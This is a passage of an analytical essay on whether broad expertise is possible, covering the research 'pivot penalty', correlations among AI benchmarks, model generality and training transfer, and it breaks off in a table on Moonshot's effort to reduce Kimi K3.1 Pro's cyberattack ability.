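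These figures leave out work that never reached a journal. Among 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018, nearly all of those closest to the author's earlier work were eventually published, but only about two-thirds of the most distant ones were. If that holds for research in general, including unpublished work lowers the most distant work's chance of being a hit from 2.2 to about 1.5 per cent.

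The penalty appeared in 93.5 per cent of 153 research fields, and it grew steeper over time in 88 per cent of them, as expected if fields keep getting deeper. The ten exceptions contain only 0.18 per cent of the papers. They include visual arts and distributed computing, where researchers rely heavily on books or conference proceedings, so a measure based on journals works poorly.

The pandemic gave researchers an unusually good reason to change topics. In 2020 they published about 95,500 papers on COVID-19, working in larger teams than usual and with more first-time collaborators. These papers were too new to have collected many citations, so Hill and colleagues judged them by how often past papers in the same journal had become hits. Papers further from a researcher's earlier work still did worse overall. This pattern appeared in 60 per cent of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with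 90 per cent for other papers from that year, but some fields had so few COVID-19 papers that chance could have reversed the result.

### Why moving is costly

Researchers who move to a new field may lack expertise in it. They may have the expertise but no reputation there, so others overlook their work. Or weaker researchers may move more often, in which case moving itself does no harm. Hill and colleagues partly test these explanations by comparing increasingly similar papers from 2005 to 2010. The table gives the estimated difference in the chance of a hit between pivot sizes of 0 and 1.

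| Papers compared | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All papers in the sample | 7.5 |
| By the same researcher | 4.1 |
| By the same researcher, in journals of the same field | 4.3 |
| By the same researcher, in the same journal | 3.1 |

The first figure is larger than the difference between 7.4 and 2.2 per cent because it comes from a different sample and is based on a straight line extended across the whole scale.

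Comparing each researcher only with themselves cuts the gap by 45 per cent, so a large part of the penalty reflects which researchers choose to move. Pivot size averages about 0.7 when researchers enter a broad field that is new to them and about 0.5 otherwise. Comparing all papers, Hill and colleagues estimate that a typical move of this kind lowers the chance of a hit by about 2 percentage points, or 40 per cent of its usual level. The same-researcher figure in the table implies a more modest drop of about 0.8 points.

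The remaining gap could reflect when people move, for example if they try something new after running out of good ideas. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at researchers who had an outside reason to move. When journals retracted a paper, scientists who had cited it more than once, but had not written it, moved farther from their earlier work than similar scientists did. Their pivot size rose by 0.037 and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points. Scaled up to a full pivot, that is a loss of 19 percentage points, more than four times the same-researcher estimate.

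Forced moves may well carry a larger penalty than chosen ones. But a retraction also discredits work these scientists were building on, which could harm their later papers even if they had not moved. In a smaller study of 843 psychologists who had repeatedly cited findings that failed to replicate, the same calculation implies a loss of more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible for a probability. This is a reason to suspect such harm, though the estimate is very imprecise and may just be noise. The retractions are good evidence that self-selection does not explain the whole penalty, but they do not give a reliable estimate of its size.

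**Reputation.** Comparing papers within the same journal shrinks the gap by about 26 per cent. Papers in the same journal have roughly the same readers, so the gap should mostly disappear if readers ignored newcomers from other fields only because they never came across their work. The 26 per cent may overstate the role of reputation, because weak papers are less likely to get into good journals, and comparing papers within one journal therefore hides part of any real difference in quality. It may also understate that role, because readers of the same journal may still pay more attention to names they know.

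Other results also suggest that reputation is not the main cause. Stock-market investors put a lower value on companies' more distant patents, although they have little reason to care whether an inventor is known in a field. The penalty also appears in the first three years of a career, when researchers have little reputation to leave behind. Among researchers with equal recent output, the estimated gap was 5.0 points at that stage and 3.1 points after ten years or more, although the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

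Applicants to doctoral programmes have even less of a reputation. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that an average-sized change of field lowered their chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15 per cent. The penalty seemed smaller for applicants with a recommender in the new field, but this difference was not statistically significant on the main measure of distance between fields. Such a recommender might help by vouching for an unknown applicant, or having one might just be a sign that the applicant has already learned some of the subject.

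**Expertise.** Missing expertise probably explains the largest part of the remaining penalty, but the evidence is indirect because nobody tested how much these researchers knew. The penalty persists in large teams and in teams with new co-authors, which seems to count against this explanation, since teammates could have supplied the missing knowledge. However, the main figures for papers use the average pivot size of a team's members, so a team with a high average may have few members who already know the field. A better test would compare newcomers who work with an established expert in the field to newcomers who don't.

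Kao and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report an outside evaluator's concerns about an earlier version of the work. These include the use of journals rather than fields, the timing of rewards, and unexplored benefits of moving. The published study addresses some of these concerns. The penalty remains when 154 research fields replace the journals, and it is similar for citations counted over two, five or ten years. But these checks track citations to a single paper, so they would miss any benefit that appears only in the researcher's later papers.

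### When generalists do better

The pivot penalty falls on people entering a new field, and an established generalist can keep working in two fields without incurring it. Suppose a scientist's recent papers cite biology and statistics journals equally. Another paper with the same mix has a pivot size of 0, and one that cites only the biology journals has a pivot size of 0.29. If a pure biologist writes a paper that cites only statistics journals, its pivot size is 1.

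Studies find that whether generalists or specialists do better depends on the state of their field. In a 2019 paper, Florenta Teodoridis, Michaël Bikard and Keyvan Vakili studied mathematicians after the Soviet Union's collapse suddenly gave Western researchers access to a large body of Soviet work. This sped up some areas of mathematics much more than others. Specialists did better in the areas that sped up, where using the new results took deep knowledge, and generalists did better where change was slower. In a 2015 paper on inventors, Eduardo Melero and Neus Palomeras found that teams with a generalist tended to produce more highly cited patents, particularly when the technology was uncertain.

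*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) followed machine-learning researchers through the rise of deep learning, the method behind most current AI. After 2013, those who stuck more closely to their earlier topics published more but had less impact. This is compatible with the result for mathematicians if the value of staying in one area depends on how the field changes. People who know existing methods well benefit from new results that build on those methods, but their knowledge becomes less valuable when a new approach replaces them. A researcher who switched to deep learning and stayed there would count as adaptable without being a generalist.

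The same distinction helps to reconcile the pivot penalty with evidence that Nobel laureates had often studied or worked outside their main discipline. Someone who learns a second subject as a student does most of the learning before having a research record to depart from. The pivot penalty also concerns single papers, while the evidence on laureates concerns whole careers, and a later move that weakens the first papers can still produce more hits over a career. For example, a researcher who writes 50 papers, each with a 5 per cent chance of being a hit, can expect 2.5 hits. If a move lowers the chance to 3 per cent for ten papers and then raises it to 6 per cent for the other 40, the expected number is 2.7. Nobody has measured whether the later rise happens, and the laureates' breadth could still be partly an artefact of selection or of longer biographies.

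In Jones's model, individual breadth can decline without any change in human ability. The trends among inventors appeared within 25 years, far too short a time for human brains to have evolved. The age at which physicists made their great achievements fell and then rose again within a few decades, and it is hard to see how their abilities could have changed in that way. A specialist today may know as much as an eighteenth-century polymath did, but the same amount of learning covered several fields then.

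## How broad AI models are

The three claims about breadth can also be tested on AI systems, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as a few hundred science questions or programming problems, with a scoring rule. Most models in these studies are large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text.

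### Correlations between benchmarks

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. Three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and next-word prediction, accounted for 82 per cent of the variance. Reasoning correlated with comprehension at 0.51 but with next-word prediction at only 0.22. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, and the sample was effectively smaller than 29 because it included several sizes of the same model.

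*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a much larger sample: 591 models, left from 3,862 in a public repository after near-copies and withdrawn models were removed. Scores on all 12 tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, while in people it usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent.

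Part of this difference comes from measurement. Ilić and Gignac's tests had a typical reliability of 0.97, while the subtests of a human IQ test probably have a reliability of about 0.8. Spearman's correction for unreliability would raise the human correlations to between 0.56 and 0.63. Ilić and Gignac's tests were also more alike than those in a good human battery, since none of them measured spatial ability.

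Among these models, those that scored higher on questions about law, business ethics and philosophy also tended to score higher on questions about medicine and health, with a correlation of 0.98. This has no obvious parallel in people's professional knowledge, since few lawyers have studied medicine.

Studies of newer models also find a strong general factor:

- Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variance.
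- Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used scores from July 2026 for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting for how much reasoning it does. The first component accounted for 79 per cent of the variance.
- Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that the first component accounted for 90 per cent on five benchmarks, but only 19 models had scores on all five.

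The percentage of variance explained by the first component depends on which benchmarks are included. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first component explains only about half the variance in a wider collection, which includes tests of video and of controlling a computer desktop. The *ADELE technical blog* similarly argues that studies will disagree on the number of factors as long as their tests do not cover most of the relevant abilities.

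Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that use software tools, but they did not form a separate factor. A model's average score on the other benchmarks predicted 77 per cent of the variance in these four, and a three-factor summary raised this to 81 per cent. So at least some tests of practical work measure largely the same differences between models as academic tests.

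The correlation claim therefore holds for models, and the correlations are generally stronger than in people.

### The effect of size and release date

A sample of models differs from a sample of adults because it mixes old models with new ones and small models with large ones. A sample of children aged four to fourteen would have the same problem. Vocabulary and running speed would correlate strongly because older children are better at both.

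Release date could produce a general factor by itself. Suppose it accounts for 60 per cent of the variance in each of five benchmarks, and that the scores are otherwise unrelated. Every pair of benchmarks then correlates at 0.6, and the first component accounts for

(1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 68 per cent

of the variance. This is more than g accounts for in people, even though a model that beat its contemporaries on one benchmark would be no more likely than any other to beat them on the next.

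To deal with this, researchers detrend the scores. They fit a line that predicts each benchmark score from the release date, subtract the prediction, and correlate what remains. The question then becomes whether models that are good for their date on one benchmark are also good for their date on others. If date accounts for a share s of the variance in both benchmarks, a correlation of r becomes

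(r − s) / (1 − s)

In Krakauer's data, date accounted for 47 to 72 per cent of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. A first component that explains 90 per cent of the variance implies an average correlation of about 0.875. With s at 0.57, the formula reduces this to 0.71. Krakauer found the same average after detrending, and all ten correlations were still positive.

| Study | What the researcher removed | Measure | Before | After |
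|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | Release date | First component's share of the variance | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | Release date | First factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Kearns | Model size | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |

The last row comes from *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), which analysed 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning and language puzzles. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable values a model learns in training.

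A substantial general factor remains in all three studies, but the estimates are rough. The 95 per cent interval for Zhu's drop of 14.9 points runs from a rise of about 5 points to a drop of about 33. Krakauer's straight line may remove too little of the effect of release date, because progress sped up in 2024. Adjusting for date also doesn't remove the effect of model size, since companies often release a large model and a small, cheap one together, and the large one will usually be better at everything.

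Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for model size, and that controlling for size shows it to be illusory. But the dominant factor broke up because Kearns also rescaled the scores to give more weight to gains near the top or bottom of the scale. In the ordinary analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variance the tests shared. In Kearns's preferred model, which includes both the rescaling and size, three factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. With the rescaling alone, the figures were 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so including size made almost no difference.

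Even if size explained the whole general factor, the factor would still be real. Size may itself make models better at many things at once, and controlling for it would then remove the cause we were looking for. An argument from correlated abilities to an all-round machine needs a cause that designers can increase, and they can increase size. Ilić and Gignac found that size correlated at 0.54 with their general factor, with the largest gains among small models, so size is not the only cause.

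### One underlying ability, or many separate investments

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but developers improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

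In the deep world, a model would improve even at tasks its developers had never thought of. In the contingent world, a model could still become competent in every field, but only if someone paid to train it in each one.

Epoch AI's second component is weak evidence for the contingent world. It separates models that are good at working with software tools, mostly versions of Anthropic's Claude, from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. But the component was only borderline significant, and any component that is independent of an all-positive first one must have both positive and negative weights. Some contrast between strengths and weaknesses was therefore expected, and the data determine only which benchmarks fall on each side.

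A better test would use an ability that developers had no reason to train. Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close by adapting three psychological tests for models. In the first, a matrix test, the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of figures and fills in the missing one. The second involves searching boxes for hidden tokens without reopening empty boxes, and the third involves sorting cards by a rule that changes without warning. Across ten models, the combined score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, as we would expect in the deep world. But the matrix test with images correlated with that average at only 0.09. With ten models, the 95 per cent interval for the second correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so it is very weak evidence by itself.

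### Do models' abilities trade off?

Krakauer argues that models are becoming more specialised once the general factor is accounted for, and that ability in one area now comes at the expense of another. The main evidence comes from subtracting the first component from the five benchmark scores and correlating the remainders, the method Walker and Caddigan tested on decathletes. Seven of the ten correlations became negative, and the average was −0.24.

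That average is almost exactly the −0.25 that the fixed-total artefact produces with five scores. The artefact arises here because the benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so subtracting that component removes roughly each model's own average. Krakauer also found that four of six pairs stayed negative in two successive periods on a four-benchmark battery. With four scores the artefact averages −0.33, so most pairs should be negative in both periods anyway.

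Only the pattern around the average is informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at +0.59, and school arithmetic and short programming tasks at +0.53. Correlations between the two groups were strongly negative, reaching −0.80 for school arithmetic and graduate science. This is reasonable evidence that the benchmarks fall into two groups, but not that getting better at one group makes a model worse at the other. When Krakauer removed only the date trend and kept each model's overall level, school arithmetic and graduate science correlated at +0.47, so models that were good for their date at one tended to be good at the other.

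Krakauer also reports that no second factor passed a significance test, but the test could hardly have found one. To pass, a second component needed a variance of at least 1.48. Five standardised scores have a total variance of 5, and the first component accounted for 4.5 of it.

The "fall" in the title refers to the general factor's decline in newer models. On the five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 per cent among seven from the following six months. Range restriction could explain some of this drop, because average scores had risen from 59 to 80 per cent and the best models were nearing the maximum score on some tests. The lowest figure, 64 per cent, comes from four benchmarks and the four newest models. It is uninformative, because with so few models the first component would average roughly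 60 per cent even if the four benchmarks were unrelated.

Burnell and colleagues have somewhat better evidence of a trade-off, because it involves a change developers make to a model. This change, instruction tuning, is extra training that teaches a model to follow requests instead of just continuing a text. Tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at next-word prediction (−0.50), though they may also have differed from untuned models in other ways. Few users would mind the weaker next-word prediction, since they want answers rather than a good imitation of ordinary web text.

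None of these studies compared models that differed only in their mix of training subjects, so trade-offs within a model remain possible.

### Measuring models against a list of human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) directly measured how capable AI models are, which correlations do not show. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that at least matches the range and level of mental ability of an educated adult. To make this testable, they took ten abilities from the hierarchy that grew out of Carroll's work on mental tests and scored each out of 10.

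| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

OpenAI's models have clearly uneven capabilities. In two years they gained 30 points, 13 of them in mathematics and reasoning, but none in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. GPT-5 cannot form lasting memories, which in a person with its reading and mathematics scores would be treated as a medical problem.

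The total hides much of this. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights and asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions could count as generally intelligent, however fast it is. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also criticises averaging, because strong abilities can make up for missing ones. If we multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would get zero, because at least one of its scores is zero.

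The zero for memory may understate what a model can do in practice, because developers give models access to stored notes and let them read very long documents. Reynolds regards this as faking memory. Krakauer compares testing such a model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. Both are partly right, since notes are enough to remember a client's address, but it is less clear that they can replace what a person learns from a year in a job.

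Because of the 10-point ceiling, a model that proves new theorems gets the same score in mathematics as one that matches an educated adult. So the total measures how far a model falls short of an educated adult and cannot show that it has overtaken the experts in any field.

The list also leaves out bodily senses and movement. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares it with a fuller version of the human hierarchy, whose 16 broad abilities include touch, smell, awareness of one's own movements, and physical coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues restricted their definition to what a digital system can do, so a system could score 100 without being able to change a tyre or stitch a wound.

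The public argument over newer models did not rely on this test. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes an exchange on 6 September 2026 about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. The AI critic Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. Marcus had helped write the test-based definition, but he now argued from ten requirements in a bet, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence. GPT-6 Astra's ten separate scores on the test would be better evidence of whether it has the versatility of an educated adult than either man's answer.

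### Is the same model best at everything?

The joint-top claim fails for models much as it does for people, although the leaders are closer together. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the model led three of the main benchmarks. On two others it trailed only other OpenAI models, and on three more it came second to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

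By August the lead was split among more companies. Green Flag Digital's *August 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's summary of published rankings, gives Claude Opus 5 the top score on Artificial Analysis's overall index, 63, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 62 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 with 61 each. The leader changed even between versions of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests meant to measure abstract reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Fable 5 led the first version, GPT-5.6 Sol the second and Opus 5 the third.

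Different models can lead on different benchmarks even when there is a strong general factor. The average correlation between Zhu's benchmarks was 0.79. In the bell-curve model, if two abilities correlate at 0.8, only about 38 per cent of those in the top 1 per cent on one are also in the top 1 per cent on the other. A different leader on each benchmark is therefore not evidence that the leaders gave up one ability to gain another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) similarly finds that a single capability score for each model predicts most benchmark results well, although some models specialise.

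In the debate about all-round AI, it matters less if the joint-top claim fails for models than if it fails for people. If four models score within two points of each other on a task and all outperform most experts, it hardly matters which one is first.

### One model in many fields

The capacity claim requires a standard of competence, which rankings don't provide because they only compare models with one another. In 2025, GPT-5 was already good at several things by the standard of an educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and 9 out of 10 for general knowledge.

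Krakauer's five benchmarks include harder questions than that, in graduate-level science, competition mathematics and programming. OpenAI's o1-preview and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had the highest combined scores. A model good at only one of these subjects could not have come top, because the five benchmarks count almost equally.

GPT-5.5's results in April 2026 also covered several kinds of work. It led three benchmarks, including one of command-line tasks and one that simulates paid professional work. According to Artificial Analysis, its largest gains were on a test of factual knowledge and false answers (14 points) and a test of customer service (7 points).

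These scores do not by themselves show that one model matches the experts in each field. A model leads a benchmark by beating other models. Even when researchers call a score superhuman, as Kearns notes, they often mean that the model beats the average person, who is not an expert in chemistry or law.

Zhu adds that benchmark scores don't show how well a model would do in real professional work, which is less tidy than a test. To test the capacity claim at expert level, researchers would have to give one model and practitioners from each field the same realistic tasks. The benchmarks do support a weaker claim, that one model can be at least as good as an educated adult in several academic subjects at once.

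### Failures on easy questions

An expert who can design a new algorithm can normally also count the chairs in a photograph. AI models with advanced skills sometimes lack such basic ones. Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models from 2025 and found that the models did worse with images than with text on all three psychological tasks.

In an earlier study, people solved about 81 per cent of the matrix puzzles with figures, but a pilot group of nine solved only about 43 per cent of a version with letters and symbols. Models did better with text. GPT-5 solved 54 per cent of the multiple-choice text puzzles, more than the human average. In the search for hidden tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only images of the boxes, and 0.99 when it also had a text description of the same situation.

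Text and image puzzles are not exactly equivalent, and the human groups had only nine or eleven people. But the text added to the token search contained no new information, so GPT-5 could plan the search, and its difficulty was reading the facts from the image.

Some models' scores also varied widely from run to run. In three identical runs of the easier token search with images, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Gemini 3 Pro had a perfect score in all three runs of that version but averaged 0.79 on a harder one, with a standard deviation of 0.24. One good run shows that a model can do such a task, but anyone relying on the model needs it to succeed every time.

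Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which versions of the tasks people and models found hard. The typical correlation between two people's patterns of scores was 0.79. Gemini 3 Pro's correlation with people was 0.79, and GPT-5's was 0.72. The correlations for the other eight models were near zero or negative, meaning that some did relatively well where people struggled and badly where people did well. When a person succeeds at a hard task, we normally infer that they can do easier ones, but that inference would have been unsafe for most of these models.

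*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes defining a model's generality by plotting how often it succeeds at each level of difficulty and measuring how scattered its successes are. Suppose two models have the same average, but one fails only on the hardest tasks while the other also fails on some trivial ones. The first counts as more general because its successes are less scattered. This captures users' complaint that a brilliant model made a silly mistake. However, a model also scores lower if it succeeds over a wider range of difficulty, so one that solves everything up to a certain level counts as more general than one that solves everything up to twice that level. The measure is therefore useful only for comparing models of similar overall ability.

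### Long tasks, unfamiliar tasks and physical work

Small error rates matter more in long tasks. If a job has 100 steps, a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and a single mistake makes the job fail, the model succeeds only 37 per cent of the time. But if it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it succeeds about 90 per cent of the time.

Mistakes are easiest to fix when a task gives clear feedback, as when a program crashes. In an unfamiliar setting, a model may first have to work out what it is supposed to do. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small interactive worlds it has never seen, where it has to plan over many moves. In the spring of 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. A common mistake was to learn correctly what one action did but draw the wrong conclusion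 from it about how the whole world worked.

Those scores soon went out of date. According to Green Flag Digital, by August Claude Opus 5 was far ahead of other models on ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90 per cent on the second version, which uses still puzzles instead of interactive worlds. The spring results still show that a high average on familiar kinds of task did not guarantee even modest performance on a new kind. GPT-5.5 led several benchmarks of professional and software work that spring but scored less than 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

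Much professional work is also open-ended in that nobody can write down the right answer in advance. A benchmark has to score every attempt, whether by an answer key, a working program or a grader's judgement, which favours tasks that are easy to check. A high score on such tasks is weaker evidence of how well a model can decide which research question to pursue, or when to tell a client that a project should stop.

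Physical work is even further from what these tests cover. Language-model benchmarks can test whether a model knows how surgeons close a wound or how electricians trace a fault, but not whether a machine can physically do either. The claim that one AI system will surpass human experts in every field therefore also needs evidence from robotics if "every field" includes surgery, sport and the skilled trades.

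## Differences between people and machines that change the inference

Few people are experts in more than one or two fields, but this is evidence against machines with broad expertise only if the causes of human specialisation also apply to machines. People need years to learn a field, cannot copy a colleague's knowledge, and usually earn more by specialising and paying others for the rest. Some of these limits hardly apply to an AI model, and others apply in a different form.

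### Learning time

A person mostly learns one subject at a time, so a 40-year career has room for perhaps two to sixteen fields, depending on how many hours each takes. A language model learns its subjects together, since one training step can adjust its parameters using passages on kidney disease, contract law and Portuguese verbs, with thousands of processors sharing the work.

A large language model can be trained on far more text than anyone could read. According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and averages about three-quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 11.6 trillion words. A 2019 review by the psychologist Marc Brysbaert put the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, someone who read eight hours a day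 for 60 years would read 2.5 billion words. Reading K2's training text would take about 4,600 such lifetimes. Alibaba's Qwen3 models, also from 2025, used about 36 trillion tokens, which would take nearly 11,000 lifetimes to read.

A model can also practise many fields in parallel. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training makes the methods that succeed more likely. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a newer model that practised "hundreds of downstream domains" jointly and improved in all of them. Park (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시*, reports some of its gains over the previous model, K3: from 55.95 to 61.2 on long programming tasks, from 58.8 to 70.4 on financial research, and from 8.9 to 37.0 on business operations. Fields compete for a developer's computing budget as they do for a person's hours, but a developer can buy more processors, while a person's career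 has a limited length.

Counting lifetimes exaggerates the advantage, because models learn less from each word than people do. Researchers who study language learning often estimate that a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by age 13. K2's training text was more than 100,000 times as long. This inefficiency matters little in programming, which has an enormous written record. But in a craft that people teach by demonstration and seldom write about, a model might run out of material before it reached the level of an apprentice.

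Still, lack of time is the clearest reason no person can master every field, and this limit mostly doesn't apply to machines. The growing literature pushes human inventors into narrower specialities, but for machines it mainly adds to the developer's costs.

### Copying

A country that needs 1,000 more cardiologists has to train 1,000 people, which takes 10 million hours of study if each needs 10,000. A developer trains a model once and stores the result as a file of parameters. Every copy of the file has everything the model learned in training.

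Copying makes breadth worth much more. Few students would earn back the cost of learning both veterinary medicine and maritime law, but a developer can spread that cost over millions of users, a handful of whom need both. Human all-rounders are also rare because each additional skill required rules out more people, whereas copying could make machine all-rounders common even if training seldom produced one. If only one training run in a hundred produced a good all-rounder, the developer could discard the other ninety-nine and copy that one.

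Copying a model does not make any single copy broader. Suppose a developer trains one copy further on chemistry and another on law. Averaging their parameters sometimes preserves part of what each has learned, but it does not reliably produce a model that is good at both. Most models also do not change their parameters while people use them, so whatever one copy works out for a customer is lost to the other copies unless someone saves it and trains on it later.

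Developers can also pass abilities from one model to another through distillation, which means training the second model on the first one's answers. Fortune (2026) reports that the company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Distillation passes on only what the answers contain, so the second model can inherit gaps as well as strengths.

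Identical copies also share their mistakes. If three human reviewers each independently miss a certain kind of error 20 per cent of the time, all three will miss it in 0.8 per cent of cases. Three copies of one model with the same miss rate could all miss it in as many as 20 per cent. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, similarly worries that research ideas become more alike over time when everyone uses the same or similar models. A thousand copies of an all-round model would therefore be less useful than one would expect from their number on problems that need different points of view.

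### Interference and transfer

If learning one field damages knowledge of another, neither more time nor more copies will produce an all-rounder. Neural networks can have a severe form of this problem, called catastrophic forgetting. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on addition problems involving the number one, such as 1 + 6, and then on problems involving two. As it learned the second set, it quickly lost the ability to solve the first.

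It happens because the same parameters store both sets of answers. Let L_A and L_B be a model's errors in fields A and B. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which changing the parameters raises an error fastest, and training takes small steps in the opposite direction. A step of size η on field B alone changes the error in field A by about

ΔL_A ≈ −η (∇L_A · ∇L_B)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, so learning B reduces the error in A. This is transfer. If they point in opposing directions, learning B increases the error in A. When a step includes both fields, the change becomes

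ΔL_A ≈ −η (|∇L_A|² + ∇L_A · ∇L_B)

If both gradients have length 1 and their dot product is −0.4, training on B alone worsens A by 0.4η, but training on both improves A by 0.6η. Mixing the fields therefore prevents most forgetting, even when they conflict somewhat. People handle learning in sequence much better than simple networks do. One influential theory is that the brain also does some mixing, by replaying old memories alongside new ones.

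Mixed training does not add storage space, so fields could still compete for it. In experiments with artificial facts, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) found that language models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. They estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 400 times as many, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Its design probably stores somewhat less per parameter, and a fact must appear many times in training to be stored this efficiently. Even so, a lack of space for facts is unlikely to limit a large model to a few fields. The estimate does not cover skills such as diagnosing a patient.

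Experiments give mixed results on whether gains in one subject carry over to others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics improved little in other areas. They then trained one base model on mathematics alone in two ways. Training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at other things, while reinforcement learning preserved its general abilities and also improved other kinds of reasoning.

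*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation. Among models that had learned a new task equally well, those whose answers on that task differed most from the original model's forgot the most. Reinforcement learning tends to change these answers less, so forgetting depends on the training method as well as the subjects taught.

Transfer also depends on a model's initial training text. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models in six areas. Performance in mathematics, programming and science, which are common in the initial training text, improved even when the models were trained in other areas, while performance in logic puzzles, simulation and reading tables improved mainly with training in those same areas. This resembles the human evidence that training helps with related tasks much more than with distant ones.

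Adapting a general model to a field does not always make it better in that field. In 2024 Jeong, Garg and colleagues compared medical language models with the general models they were built from. With three worked examples before each question, the medical versions were better in 12 per cent of comparisons, worse in 38 per cent and statistically tied in the rest. In early 2025 OpenAI reported a similar result in programming. A version of its o1 model with extra training and hand-written strategies for the International Olympiad in Informatics reached only the 49th percentile in 2024 under the contest's rules. The later o3 scored high enough for a gold medal on the same problems without hand-written strategies.

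o3 was newer and stronger as well as more general, so the OpenAI comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. The medical comparison is cleaner, but it shows only that those developers' extra training didn't help, and a better method might have. Both results still count against the assumption that a specialist machine will automatically beat a general one. We still lack an experiment that trains one large model on many fields and separate models of the same size on each field.

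### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot came close to such an experiment in October 2026, when it tried to make K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. The company was about to publish the model's parameters and did not want a freely available model to advance the state of the art in cyberattacks. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) describes how the company removed cyberattack material from the training but kept general programming.

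Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains how Moonshot measured the effect. Its test asks for working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved | Equivalent out of 21 |
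|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% | 7 |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% | 19 |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without it | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |

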